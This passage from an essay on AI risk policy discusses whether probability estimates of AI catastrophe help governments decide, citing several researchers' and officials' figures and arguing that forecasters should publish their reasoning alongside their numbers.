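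Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to reject restrictions on AI development and to choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible. One reader of the essay replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, governments should also check that their policies would help if it were high. This seems right, because declining to restrict AI is also a choice, and whether it is a good one depends partly on how probable a catastrophe is.

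Another reader objected that policy requires an estimate of what a particular measure would change, which a single probability of doom does not provide. Christiano partly meets this objection in his interview by distinguishing the risk if developers race ahead from the overall risk. In *a case for nuanced risk assessment*, a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus defends the use of probabilities because they let us track who predicts AI progress accurately, and because they complement scenarios and predictions in words. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, accepts that experts' subjective judgements may be the best evidence available, but recommends that analysts also express uncertainty in ways other than probabilities.

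The warnings would not be clearer without numbers. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called an extinction risk of at least 10% "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Yet Lina Khan, when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her figure was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor use Khan's remark to show that people interpret the same numbers very differently. But if Nanda had said only "ridiculously high" and Khan only "optimistic", nobody would have known that their estimates were close.

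Their demand that forecasters explain their evidence and methods is easier to accept. In the good case of the insider model, the forecaster's evidence supports 0.20 on the externalist description, but she may be unable to show a government that the insider is right, so the government's evidence might support a lower figure. If she publishes her reasons with her credence, officials can judge how much of her evidence they can share.

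Some decisions don't require agreement on a probability. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) reports that Ege Erdil puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029, with AI surpassing every human expert, at around 20%, while Daniel Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. They agree that either figure is high enough for society to need a workable plan. Their difference could still matter for a measure with serious drawbacks, such as a long pause in AI development, if it were justified at 50% but not at 20%.
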